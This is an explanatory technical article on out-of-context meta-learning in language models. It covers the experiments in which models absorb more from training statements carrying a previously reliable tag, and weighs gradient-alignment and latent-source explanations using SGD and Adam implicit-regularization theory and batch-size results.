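# Gradient alignment and latent-source inference as explanations of out-of-context meta-learning

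## The finding that needs explaining

In out-of-context meta-learning, earlier training changes how much a language model absorbs from new training text. Suppose a model trains on statements from two sources, and only one source's statements agree with the rest of the data. When the model then trains on new statements from both, it absorbs more from the source whose earlier statements agreed with the other data, although nothing in the new data rewards this. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) established the effect in fine-tuning experiments with invented names.

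Two of those names are bgn and qwe. One training text states that bgn is Darwin, and it begins with a string of characters that preceded correct statements earlier in training. Another states that qwe is Curie, and it begins with a string that preceded incorrect ones. Before training on either text, the model answers "King" when asked what bgn or qwe did, which is a fair guess because the data contain many royals. After training on both, it answers "Scientist" for bgn but still "King" for qwe. These answers are a simplified illustration, and the experiments measure a difference in average accuracy over hundreds of such names.

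In a July 2024 post of the same title, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov gave an everyday analogy. A person who has learned to trust Wikipedia more than the message board 4chan will take a definition of an unfamiliar word more seriously if it comes from Wikipedia. The researchers call this "internalizing" a text. A model internalizes a training text to the extent that it treats the content as true when it answers related questions that do not show the text. A model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send a traveller looking for the tower to Rome.

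### Training texts and prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as $\theta$. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a body of text, and the loss measures how bad the fit still is. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the usual loss is

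$$L(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step would be slow, and training therefore works with a batch $B$, a small sample of texts, and makes one update per batch:

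$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta),$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on the batch and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An optimizer is any rule of this kind for turning gradients into updates. Most optimizers in current use refine SGD by rescaling the step separately for different parameters, and Adafactor, the one in the main experiments here, is among them. One pass through the data is an epoch. Developers first train a model for a long time on general text, which is pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, specialised dataset.

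A language model uses the same parameters for all texts, so an update that makes the string "bgn is Darwin" more probable may also change the model's answer to "What did bgn do?". The loss on the string does not determine whether the answer changes.

When a statement is in the prompt, the model can process it while answering. This is in-context learning, which Akyurek (2025), in *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models*, describes as adaptation to examples in the input without parameter updates. Singh (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, where the information has to come from the parameters. A statement that appeared only in training can influence an answer only through the change it made to the parameters.

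Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran the prompt version for comparison, placing each statement directly before the questions about it in both training and testing. The model learned to rely on statements that opened with the reliable string and ignore those that opened with the unreliable one, and this carried over to new names. The researchers expected this result because the string is in the prompt when the model answers, and training on the questions had rewarded attention to it. Their main experiment rules out this explanation because every statement and every question is a separate training example, the researchers did not pack several examples into one stretch of text, and the test questions appear without statements.

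### The two-stage experiment

The model is Pythia-2.8B, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model pretrained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The facts come from the Cross-Verified database, a catalogue of about 2.2 million notable people, from which the researchers took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers between 2015 and 2018. For each person they wrote six questions, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They gave dates before 1900 only to the century and most twentieth-century dates only to the decade, because an exact birthday can identify a famous person by itself, which would have made a statement of who the person was redundant.

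In nearly all of the data, a fixed random string, the alias, replaces the person's name. A typical question is "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". A definition is a short training text, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", that consists of a tag, the alias and the entity that the alias is said to name. The tag is a random six-character string that stands for the source of the statement. The researchers avoided the word "define" because the model would already have learned a meaning for it in pretraining. They also obtained the effect with more natural definitions, which put the tag in front of "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra."

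In Stage 1 the model trains on definitions and question-answer pairs together. Definitions with the trusted tag always agree with the answers. For example, if the definition names xyz as Cleopatra, then the answers about xyz are that she was a queen, lived in Egypt and was born in the first century BC. Definitions with the distrusted tag never agree with the answers. For example, one definition names abc as Socrates, but the answers about abc are that he lived in the United Kingdom, died in the nineteenth century and was a king. These answers all fit one real person, but not Socrates. In Stage 2 the model trains only on definitions, for new aliases and new people.

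| Group | People | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, trusted tag | 1,000 | Definitions and answers that agree with them |
| Stage 1, distrusted tag | 1,000 | Definitions and answers that contradict them |
| Stage 1, no definition | 400 | Questions and answers under an alias |
| Stage 1, real names | 400 | Questions and answers under the person's own name |
| Stage 2, trusted tag | 320 | New definitions only |
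| Stage 2, distrusted tag | 320 | New definitions only |
| Stage 2, unfamiliar tag | 320 | New definitions only, with a tag absent from Stage 1 |
| Unseen aliases | 240 | Nothing; these aliases appear only in the test |

For each person in Stage 1, five of the six questions go into training and the sixth, which varies from person to person, is a test question. For people in Stage 2, all six are test questions. Stage 1 runs for 20 epochs and Stage 2 for 10, both with a batch size of 256. Stage 2 has one definition per person, so it contains 960 short texts and takes only about forty updates.

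The score is exact match, the fraction of questions where the model's answer is identical to an acceptable one. In Stage 2, the answer key treats every definition as true, whichever tag it carries. If a definition with the distrusted tag says that qwe is Curie, "Scientist" is the right answer for qwe. A model that learned both kinds of definition equally well would get the same score on both.

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 20 random seeds. Each seed produces new aliases and tags and reassigns the people to groups. The model may treat one string as more like a word than another, or one group may contain easier people, but these differences average out over the seeds. Since the two tags are random strings, any systematic difference between them has to come from Stage 1.

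### Results

After Stage 1, the model answers held-out questions better for aliases with a trusted-tag definition than for aliases with no definition. This is expected, because absorbing those definitions helps the model predict the training answers and so lowers the loss. But the model does slightly worse on aliases with a distrusted-tag definition than on aliases with none. It has evidently absorbed some of the false definitions too, even though doing so can only hurt it on the training questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to simple association between words that occur side by side. An explanation of the main result must therefore allow for some absorption that usefulness does not explain.

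The main result is that, after Stage 2, the model scores higher on ordinary questions about gender, dates, occupation and so on for new aliases with the trusted tag than for those with the distrusted tag. The researchers plot the gap as curves with 95% confidence intervals and call the differences in learning "small but significant". Part of the score is weak evidence of absorption, because questions about gender or occupation are close to multiple choice and the model can often guess correctly, scoring well above zero even for aliases that never occurred in training.

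In a second test, the model must name the person in answer to the question "What is the name of xyz?" No question of this form occurs in the fine-tuning data, and a lucky guess among thousands of people is very unlikely. Accuracy is lower overall, but the gap between the tags "increases substantially". The effect also appears when the question is who xyz is, what xyz means or what xyz stands for. These questions give better evidence that the model has connected the alias with the person, rather than merely shifting its guesses about occupations and centuries. The researchers could not explain one result from these questions, a higher score for the unfamiliar tag than for the trusted one.

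Within each stage, the training losses are almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so by the end the model predicts "qwe" followed by "Curie" about as well as it predicts "bgn" followed by "Darwin". This is evidence against the explanation that the model learns the trusted-tag definitions better as strings. The two kinds of definition differ in how far learning the string carries over to answering questions about the alias.

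### Why the result is puzzling

In Stage 1 there is a reason to treat the tags differently. Absorbing a trusted-tag definition lowers the loss on the questions about that alias, and absorbing a distrusted-tag definition raises it. Stage 2 has no such reason. Its loss is

$$L_{2}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} L(\theta; d),$$

where $D$ is the set of new definitions. Every definition enters with the same weight and no term involves a question. The model can bring this loss down by memorising each string and leaving its answers about bgn and qwe untouched, or by changing its answers about both in step with the definitions. The loss has no preference between these outcomes, and it has none for the mixed outcome that actually occurs. Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), makes the same point: the selective absorption happens "even though the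 loss treats all statements identically".

Krasheninnikov argues in a post that learning what the tags mean, roughly "is" for one and "isn't" for the other, is an incomplete explanation of the model's behavior. Knowing a tag's meaning would help the model when the tag is in its context, as in the prompt version of the experiment, but the question "What did qwe do?" contains no tag. The tag must have made a difference somewhere between the update on the definition and the answer to the question, and its meaning alone doesn't explain where or how.

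The researchers describe the effect as meta-learning, or learning to learn, because what Stage 1 changes is the result of later learning. Their point of comparison is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), an algorithm that Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML looks for starting parameters from which a small amount of ordinary training on a new task will generalize well. In its simplest form, with one training step of size $\alpha$ per task, it solves

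$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{held-out}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

The expression in the large brackets gives the parameters after one step on the training examples of task $i$. MAML then evaluates those parameters on held-out examples from the same task and adjusts the starting point $\theta$ to improve the result. In the tag experiment, the training example corresponds to a new definition, the held-out examples to the questions about its alias, and the starting point to the parameters at the end of Stage 1. From that starting point, an update on a trusted-tag definition improves answers to the related questions more than an update on a distrusted-tag definition.

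MAML finds such a starting point because its objective explicitly optimizes for one. Stage 1 is plain next-token training, and its loss has no term for the effect of future updates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues believe they are the first to show unambiguously that standard SGD-based training can produce this sort of meta-learning by itself, but they say they do not yet fully understand which properties of the data it requires.

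Absorbing less from the distrusted tag counts as good generalization only if that tag's definitions continue to be wrong. They would be if Stage 2 came with questions distributed like those in Stage 1, which is the case the researchers have in mind. But under the answer key they actually use, distrusted-tag definitions are true, so caution towards them lowers the model's score. The experiment directly shows only that the model learned to treat the tags differently. Whether this is an improvement depends on how reliable the tags are in the situations the model encounters next.

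### How widely the effect appears

The effect is stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, which share a design and differ in size, it first becomes noticeable at one billion parameters. The set-up should produce some dependence on size, because a model can detect that a definition contradicts the answers only if it has already learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom, and small models have learned fewer such facts. The trend is therefore weak evidence that larger models are better at meta-learning itself, since they may only have learned more of the relevant facts.

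The effect also occurs in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. Pythia-2.8B shows the same pattern over 30 seeds on a second dataset, which has four questions on each of about 6,900 books, films and other creative works. On this dataset, the gap on ordinary questions is smaller, and only the largest GPT-Neo model shows the effect.

T5-3B gives the weakest result. It is an encoder-decoder model, which processes the input with one network and generates the output with another, and its loss covers only the output. The researchers therefore had to split each definition, with the tag and alias as input and the person as output. They report the Stage 2 effect on the famous people, although the Stage 1 difference that should produce it is barely visible. They found neither the effect nor the difference on the creative works. T5 also scored close to zero on every question that asked for an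 identity, so there is little sign that it linked aliases to people. The T5 result adds little support for the effect, but the set-up changed too much for it to count as a clean failure to replicate.

The effect grows as the tags become more reliable in Stage 1 and weakens as batches get larger. It also depends on word order, appearing mostly when the person's name comes last in the definition. It occurs in networks trained from scratch too, including one for images. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) named several limitations in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, the first full version of the work: the datasets are toys, the language models train on the same data many times, which is unusual for such models, and "internalize" has a working test but no formal definition.

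### The name, and two accounts

The effect has had three names. The 2023 workshop paper *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models* called it out-of-context meta-learning. A longer version from the same year called it "meta-out-of-context learning". In that version, "out-of-context learning" meant the Stage 1 result, that definitions influence answers without appearing in the prompt, and "meta" marked the Stage 2 result. The 2024 conference paper called it implicit meta-learning, "implicit" because no part of the training procedure aims at it. Krasheninnikov explained in his post that many people had found "out-of-context" confusing, and he blamed the confusion for a rejection from the NeurIPS conference after every reviewer had voted to accept.

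Other researchers still use the discarded term "out-of-context". Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, for instance, study "inductive out-of-context reasoning", in which a model infers a hidden fact from hints scattered over many training documents and then uses it without seeing the hints again. This ability is related to out-of-context meta-learning, which instead concerns how earlier training changes the way a model learns from later data.

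The effect has two competing explanations. According to the gradient-alignment account, Stage 1 moves the parameters to a region where the gradient of a trusted-tag definition points in roughly the same direction as the gradients of questions about its alias, so training on the definition also improves the answers. According to the latent-source account, the model infers how trustworthy each source is, and this hidden variable determines what the model learns from a statement or what it later uses.

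Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who discovered the effect, proposed gradient alignment under that name. They also proposed selective retrieval, a specific version of the latent-source idea. In this version, the model stores the definitions from both sources but draws mainly on the trusted ones when it answers. They pointed out in 2023 that both hypotheses can be true. Gradient alignment concerns why training would lead to the effect, and selective retrieval concerns how the trained parameters produce it, so a measurement that supports one does not automatically count against the other.

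## How gradient descent could favour useful text

The gradient-alignment explanation relies on an approximation of how one update on a text changes the loss on another text, and on two theoretical results about many successive updates.

### The effect of one update on another text

Suppose the model makes one SGD update on a definition $d$, which moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta; d)$. Let $q$ be a question about the same alias, together with the answer that the definition implies. If the update is small, the loss on $q$ changes by about its slope times the distance moved:

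$$L(\theta'; q) - L(\theta; q) \approx \nabla L(\theta; q) \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta \, \nabla L(\theta; q) \cdot \nabla L(\theta; d).$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Training on the definition lowers the loss on the question if the sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative.

The model's gradients have 2.8 billion entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the question's gradient is (2, 1).

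| | Trusted tag | Distrusted tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the definition | (1.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Inner product with the question's gradient | 3 + 1 = 4 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Fall in the question's loss | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Fall in the definition's own loss | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity with the question's gradient | 0.99 | 0.14 |

A definition's own loss falls by the learning rate times the squared length of its gradient. In this example the model learns the two definitions at similar speeds, but training on the trusted one lowers the question's loss eight times as much. Stage 2 shows the same pattern: the training losses are nearly equal, but the model answers the two sets of questions unequally well. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, so it leaves out their lengths, which also affect the change in loss.

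In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a version of the formula to choose fine-tuning data. They looked for training examples whose gradients resembled those of a few examples of the desired skill, and training on the best 5% of about 270,000 examples often beat training on all of them. They had to replace the inner product with cosine similarity because short texts tend to have larger gradients, so the inner product favoured them too heavily.

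The approximation also seems accurate enough for single updates. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared the predicted change in each token's loss with the actual change. After an early phase of training, the correlation was close to 1. But Stage 2 has about forty updates, and the gradients change between them, so the effects have to be summed using new gradients at each step. Each update also averages over a batch of 256 definitions, so the definition of bgn supplies only one of the 256 inner products that determine the update's effect on a question about bgn.

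### Two steps in a row

The formula takes the gradients as given, so the account also needs a reason for training to change them. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives a possible reason. The paper analyses MAML and introduces a simpler method, Reptile, which it also analyses. Reptile trains for several steps on one task, moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the trained ones, and repeats this with other tasks.

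Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the losses on two batches, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting point $\theta_0$. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the corresponding Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. The first step leads to $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta g_1$. The second step uses the gradient at this new point:

$$\nabla L_2(\theta_1) = g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1 + O(\eta^2).$$

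Here $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$. After both steps the parameters are

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \eta (g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\eta^3).$$

If the batches come in the opposite order, the extra term is $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. When both orders are equally likely, the average of the two is, by the product rule,

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

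This term has a plus sign, so it moves the parameters in the direction that raises the inner product of the two gradients. A step on one batch then does more to reduce the loss on the other. MAML's update contains the same term, and for two steps the term's weight relative to the ordinary gradient is four times as large as in plain SGD. Ordinary training might therefore produce a weak version of the effect MAML is designed to produce.

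Nichol and colleagues note that the expansion holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small. Their derivation also assumes that both batches come from the same task. They show why this matters with a network that must fit sine waves of varying height and phase. Training on all the waves mixed together teaches the network to output zero, the average of all the waves. Reptile, which trains on one wave for several steps at a time, finds a starting point from which the network fits a new wave quickly.

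Stage 1 is closer to the mixed case, because texts about 2,800 people arrive in batches of 256 with no grouping by alias. If a definition is in one batch and a question about its alias is in the next, the inner product of their gradients is one of 65,536 that make up the inner product of the two batch gradients. Any push towards alignment for the trusted tag has to build up from many of these small contributions.

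### The modified loss

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended the calculation from two steps to a whole epoch. They compared SGD with gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the slope of the full loss in infinitely small steps. SGD drifts away from this path because its steps are finite. They derived a modified loss on which gradient flow stays close to SGD's average path.

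Let there be $N$ training texts in $m$ batches of $b$ texts each, and let $L_k$ be the loss on batch $k$. The modified loss is

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla L_k(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where the double bars denote the length, or norm, of a vector. The same expression splits into two penalties:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4} \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla L_k(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

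The first penalty is on the gradient of the full loss, and full-batch gradient descent has it too. The second is on the variance of the batch gradients. Averaged over all the ways of dividing the texts into batches, it equals

$$\frac{N-b}{N-1} \cdot \frac{\eta}{4b} \, \Gamma(\theta), \qquad \Gamma(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \nabla L(\theta; x_i) - \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The variance penalty is therefore proportional to the learning rate and, when the dataset is much larger than a batch, inversely proportional to the batch size. It vanishes when a single batch holds all the data. The penalty is an example of implicit regularization, a preference for some solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than the stated loss.

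Smith and colleagues tested the result on an image classifier trained with plain SGD. They used a learning rate too small to produce much implicit penalty and added the penalty to the loss explicitly. Test accuracy rose, and the best penalty strength, $2^{-6}$, matched the best learning rate in ordinary training. This is good evidence that the penalty matters in at least one network, although they caution that it may not help in every model or dataset.

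The derivation describes the average over all batch orders, so a single run can deviate from it. It assumes that the learning rate is constant and that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small. The paper calls the second assumption "an extreme approximation" because an epoch usually has many batches. Stage 1 has 16,000 texts, or about 63 batches per epoch.

The derivation also requires that each text appear exactly once per epoch, a condition that fine-tuning in epochs meets. If the two batches in the earlier expansion were drawn independently from the whole dataset, the extra term would average to $\frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$, the same term that two full-batch steps produce.

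The number of epochs may also matter. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found in image and language experiments that small batches bring no implicit-bias advantage when training passes over the data only once. Stage 1 makes 20 passes, so their result does not count against the account there. It is more of a problem for the account in the image version of the tag experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew new digit images for every batch and described the procedure as effectively one-epoch training, yet the effect still appeared. However, the aliases repeated, so the training was not single-pass in every respect.

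### The hypothesis

Krasheninnikov and colleagues build on both theoretical results and propose an explanation in two steps:

1. Stage 1 moves the model into a region where trusted-tag definitions have gradients better aligned with those of their questions than distrusted-tag definitions do. They suggest that this difference might arise because aligning the distrusted pairs would do more harm to the training loss.
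2. Stage 2 starts from that region. An update on a new trusted-tag definition therefore also moves the answers about its alias in the direction of the definition, and an update on a distrusted-tag definition does so less.

The explanation depends almost entirely on step 1. Given the first-order formula, step 2 nearly restates the finding, because if small updates on trusted-tag definitions improve the answers more, their gradients must have larger inner products with the questions' gradients. It is still unclear why Stage 1 would produce this difference, and why it would carry over to aliases the model has never encountered. New definitions share only their tag and format with the old ones, so the alignment has to depend on the tag.

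### Low variance without alignment

The theory of implicit regularization concerns variance, and the hypothesis concerns alignment. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, connect the two by comparing a number of SGD steps with the same number of full-batch steps on the same data. For two batches, their result says that SGD ends up, on average, displaced by

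$$-\frac{\eta^2}{8} \nabla \lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2, \qquad \text{where} \quad \lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_2 \rVert^2 - 2\, g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

Training can shrink this squared distance by aligning the gradients or by shortening them. The gradients (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) are perpendicular, so a step on one text does not improve the other, yet their squared distance is only 0.08. The gradients (4, 2) and (2, 1) point in the same direction but have a squared distance of 5. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that low variance favours alignment only if the norms are fixed, and in their own measurements the norms differ between the tags.

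Whether SGD favours gradients that agree also depends on what it is compared with. The first form of the modified loss contains only the squared norm of each batch gradient, with no inner products between different batches. When the loss is split in two, the penalty on the full gradient increases with those inner products and the variance penalty decreases by the same amount, so they cancel. The two-step expansion does contain an inner-product term, but gradient flow on the same two batches has an identical one. Compared with gradient flow, SGD therefore favours batch gradients with small norms but has no additional preference for ones that agree. It favours agreement only in comparison with full-batch descent at the same learning rate. That is the right comparison for asking what happens as batches grow, but it supports a narrower claim than "SGD aligns gradients".

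Nor does training have to bring gradients into agreement overall. At a point where the full gradient is zero, the gradients of the individual texts add up to zero, and therefore

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \nabla L(\theta; x_i) \cdot \nabla L(\theta; x_j) = -\sum_i \lVert \nabla L(\theta; x_i) \rVert^2.$$

Unless every gradient is zero, the average inner product between the gradients of different texts is negative. Mircea and colleagues observed something similar in pretraining, where the gradients of individual tokens came to systematically oppose one another, so that progress on some tokens undid progress on others. Some pairs of texts can still have well-aligned gradients, which is all the hypothesis requires, but it cannot rest on a general drift towards alignment across the training data.

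### From SGD to Adafactor

The main experiments used Adafactor, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Xia and colleagues show that the first-order formula must therefore multiply the question's gradient by this rescaled update rather than by the definition's raw gradient.

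The difference can reverse the sign of a definition's effect on the question's loss. Adam's first step moves every parameter by essentially the same amount, using only the signs of the gradient. In the worked example, the trusted definition's gradient changes from (1.5, 1) to (1, 1), and the distrusted definition's from (−0.5, 1.5) to (−1, 1). Their inner products with the question's gradient are now 3 and −1. The trusted definition therefore lowers the question's loss by 0.3, while the distrusted one, which helped slightly under SGD, raises it by 0.1. Later steps depend on the history of gradients and are less extreme. Raw gradients are therefore an imperfect guide to the effect of an Adafactor update.

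The theory of implicit regularization changes even more. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the modified loss for full-batch Adam. For most of training it is approximately

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{2} \left( \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} \right) \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, $\beta$ controls how long Adam averages the gradients, and $\rho$ controls how long it averages their squares. With the common values $\beta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.999$, the bracket equals 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The sign is negative, so Adam tends to hinder the reduction of gradient size that plain gradient descent encourages.

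Small batches can offset this. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, found that the net effect can be to regularize or the reverse, depending on $\beta$, $\rho$ and the batch size relative to the noise in the gradients. For SGD with momentum, which averages gradients but does not rescale them, they recover a penalty on gradient variance. For Adam, the noise terms they identify as dominant instead involve the overall size of the gradient. They neglect the term most like a variance penalty because its coefficient is small for the settings they studied.

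Given these results, the penalty of Smith and colleagues cannot be assumed to apply to the account's main experiments, so the account lacks a theoretical basis for them. The results do not refute the account, since none was derived for Adafactor or for pairs of definitions and questions, and a tendency that is weak on average could still matter for those pairs.

### Why one tag gains more than the other

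Even with plain SGD and equal gradient norms, the variance penalty would apply to all texts alike, because it contains no term for tags and the tags are random strings. The asymmetry has to come from the Stage 1 answers, so the hypothesis depends on the claim that aligning distrusted pairs does more harm to the loss.

That claim is plausible. The definition that names abc as Socrates comes with answers about a nineteenth-century British king. Their gradients would align only if learning "abc Socrates" made "king" a more likely answer. No general rule does this, because the answers fit a person unrelated to the one named. A general rule can only make Socrates-like answers more likely, which raises the loss on the training questions.

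In a simple model of the argument, the network has a separate value $c$ for each tag, which measures how strongly learning a definition with that tag shifts the answers towards the person it names. In Stage 1, the inner product between a definition and its questions is roughly $+c$ for the trusted tag and $-c$ for the distrusted one. Any pressure towards larger inner products therefore raises $c$ for the trusted tag and lowers it for the distrusted tag. In Stage 2, every definition is scored as true, so the inner product is $+c$ for both tags, and the difference in $c$ left over from Stage 1 appears as a gap in accuracy.

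But a difference in $c$ can also arise without a variance penalty. The definitions and questions repeat for 20 epochs, so when a question reappears, the parameters already hold some trace of the definition. An ordinary update on the question then strengthens the link between that trace and the answer the definition implies if the definition has a trusted tag, and weakens it if the tag is distrusted. Gradient alignment would then be a by-product of learning to use one kind of definition, and it would occur with any optimizer that fits the questions well.

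Both routes also need the network to learn a rule about tags. It could instead lower its Stage 1 loss by memorising the answers for each alias separately, but then nothing would carry over to new aliases. A preference for solutions in which definitions and questions share gradient directions might favour the rule over memorisation, in which case implicit regularization would be part of the explanation. Neither Nichol and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues show that SGD has this preference in this setting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say it is unclear what produces the alignment, and in particular whether SGD's implicit bias is responsible.

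## What gradient measurements and batch size show

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the gradient-alignment account by measuring whether gradients are better aligned for the trusted tag before Stage 2 begins. They also varied the batch size, because the variance penalty shrinks as batches grow.

### Gradients of definitions the model has not seen

For the measurements, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the Stage 2 definitions and questions but computed their gradients while the model was still training on Stage 1. The model had already met both tags by then, but it had never trained on these aliases. For a set $D$ of $n$ definitions with $k$ questions each, the average alignment is

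$$\bar{\rho}(D) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i,\,j} \rho\big(\nabla L(\theta; d_i),\, \nabla L(\theta; q_{ij})\big),$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the $j$-th question about the alias in definition $d_i$, together with the answer that the definition implies, and $\rho$ is a measure of similarity. Each gradient covers all the model's parameters. The researchers tried three measures, and they repeated the comparison for the definitions and questions of Stage 1 itself.

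| Measure | New definitions, 10 seeds | Stage 1 definitions, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Higher for the trusted tag | Higher for the trusted tag |
| Inner product | Higher for the trusted tag | Higher for the trusted tag |
| Squared distance | No difference, or larger for the trusted tag | Smaller for the trusted tag |

For new definitions, the squared distance is oddly larger for the trusted tag, even though a larger value means less agreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the trusted tag's longer gradients. For example, suppose that a trusted definition and its question have gradients of length 3 and 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.4, while the distrusted pair has lengths of 2.5 and 1.8 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. The trusted pair has the higher inner product, 2.4 against 1.35, but also the larger squared distance, 8.2 against 6.8.

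The explanation is reasonable, but squared distance is also the measure closest to the theory. The variance in SGD's implicit penalty is half the average squared distance over all pairs of training texts:

$$\Gamma(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \nabla L(\theta; x_i) - \nabla L(\theta; x_j) \rVert^2.$$

During Stage 1 the penalty applies only to Stage 1 texts, and for those the squared distance does favour the trusted tag. This is weak support for the theory, because the distrusted definitions in Stage 1 come with answers that contradict them, so the gradients of the two should align poorly in any model that has begun to use definitions. The measured pairs also account for a tiny part of the variance, since only 5,000 of the roughly 128 million pairs of Stage 1 texts join a trusted definition to one of its own training questions.

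Two features of the method make even the clearer results harder to interpret. The researchers could hold only a few such large gradients in memory, so they compared each definition only with questions about its own alias. The similarity they measured might therefore reflect a resemblance between trusted-tag definitions and questions in general, which would not help the model learn who bgn is. The gradients also average over every token in a text. A definition and a question about its alias both contain the alias, so some of the similarity may come from predicting the alias's characters rather than the answer.

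### Alignment that accompanies the effect

Even if these worries are unfounded and trusted-tag definitions are better aligned with their own questions, this would show only that alignment accompanies the effect. By the first-order formula, that is close to restating the effect. Any mechanism that makes the model absorb more from the trusted tag must therefore show up as better alignment for that tag, whether the mechanism is SGD's implicit bias or an inference about which source to trust.

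The measurements show that the difference exists before the first update of Stage 2 and that it appears in the raw gradients, although Adafactor rescales gradients before using them.

Research on knowledge editing helps show how much gradient similarity can explain. Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model, and a "ripple effect" is the resulting change in related facts. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They found correlations as high as 0.85 between the size of a ripple effect and the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original fact and the related one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses gradient similarity as a working proxy for ripple effects.

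Gradient similarity also predicts changes that make no sense. After being edited to state that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the plain and negated statements were very similar. Gradient similarity thus indicates where an update will spread, but not whether it should spread there or why the gradients are similar. Qin and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and do not claim causation.

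The more substantive claim is that the noise of small batches causes the alignment. To test it, an experiment has to change the noise.

### Larger batches

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the batch size to change the amount of noise. They trained Pythia-2.8B to convergence in a single stage, mixing the Stage 1 data with the new definitions. Single-stage training produces the effect just as strongly as two-stage training, but its results are harder to interpret because the two sets of data may interact.

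The gap between the tags shrank as the batches grew. The largest batch held about 16,000 of the roughly 17,000 texts, which is nearly full-batch training, and the effect almost disappeared. At the same learning rate, the variance penalty of Smith and colleagues would be more than a thousand times weaker at this size than at the usual 256, so the result is in the direction the account predicts.

The researchers also varied the batch size for Pythia-1B, using five seeds. Larger batches again tended to weaken the effect, but the researchers note that the trend may reverse at batch size 32. According to the formula, the penalty should be about eight times as strong at batch size 32 as at 256. A real reversal would therefore be evidence against a simple link between the penalty and the effect, but five seeds are too few to establish that the trend reverses.

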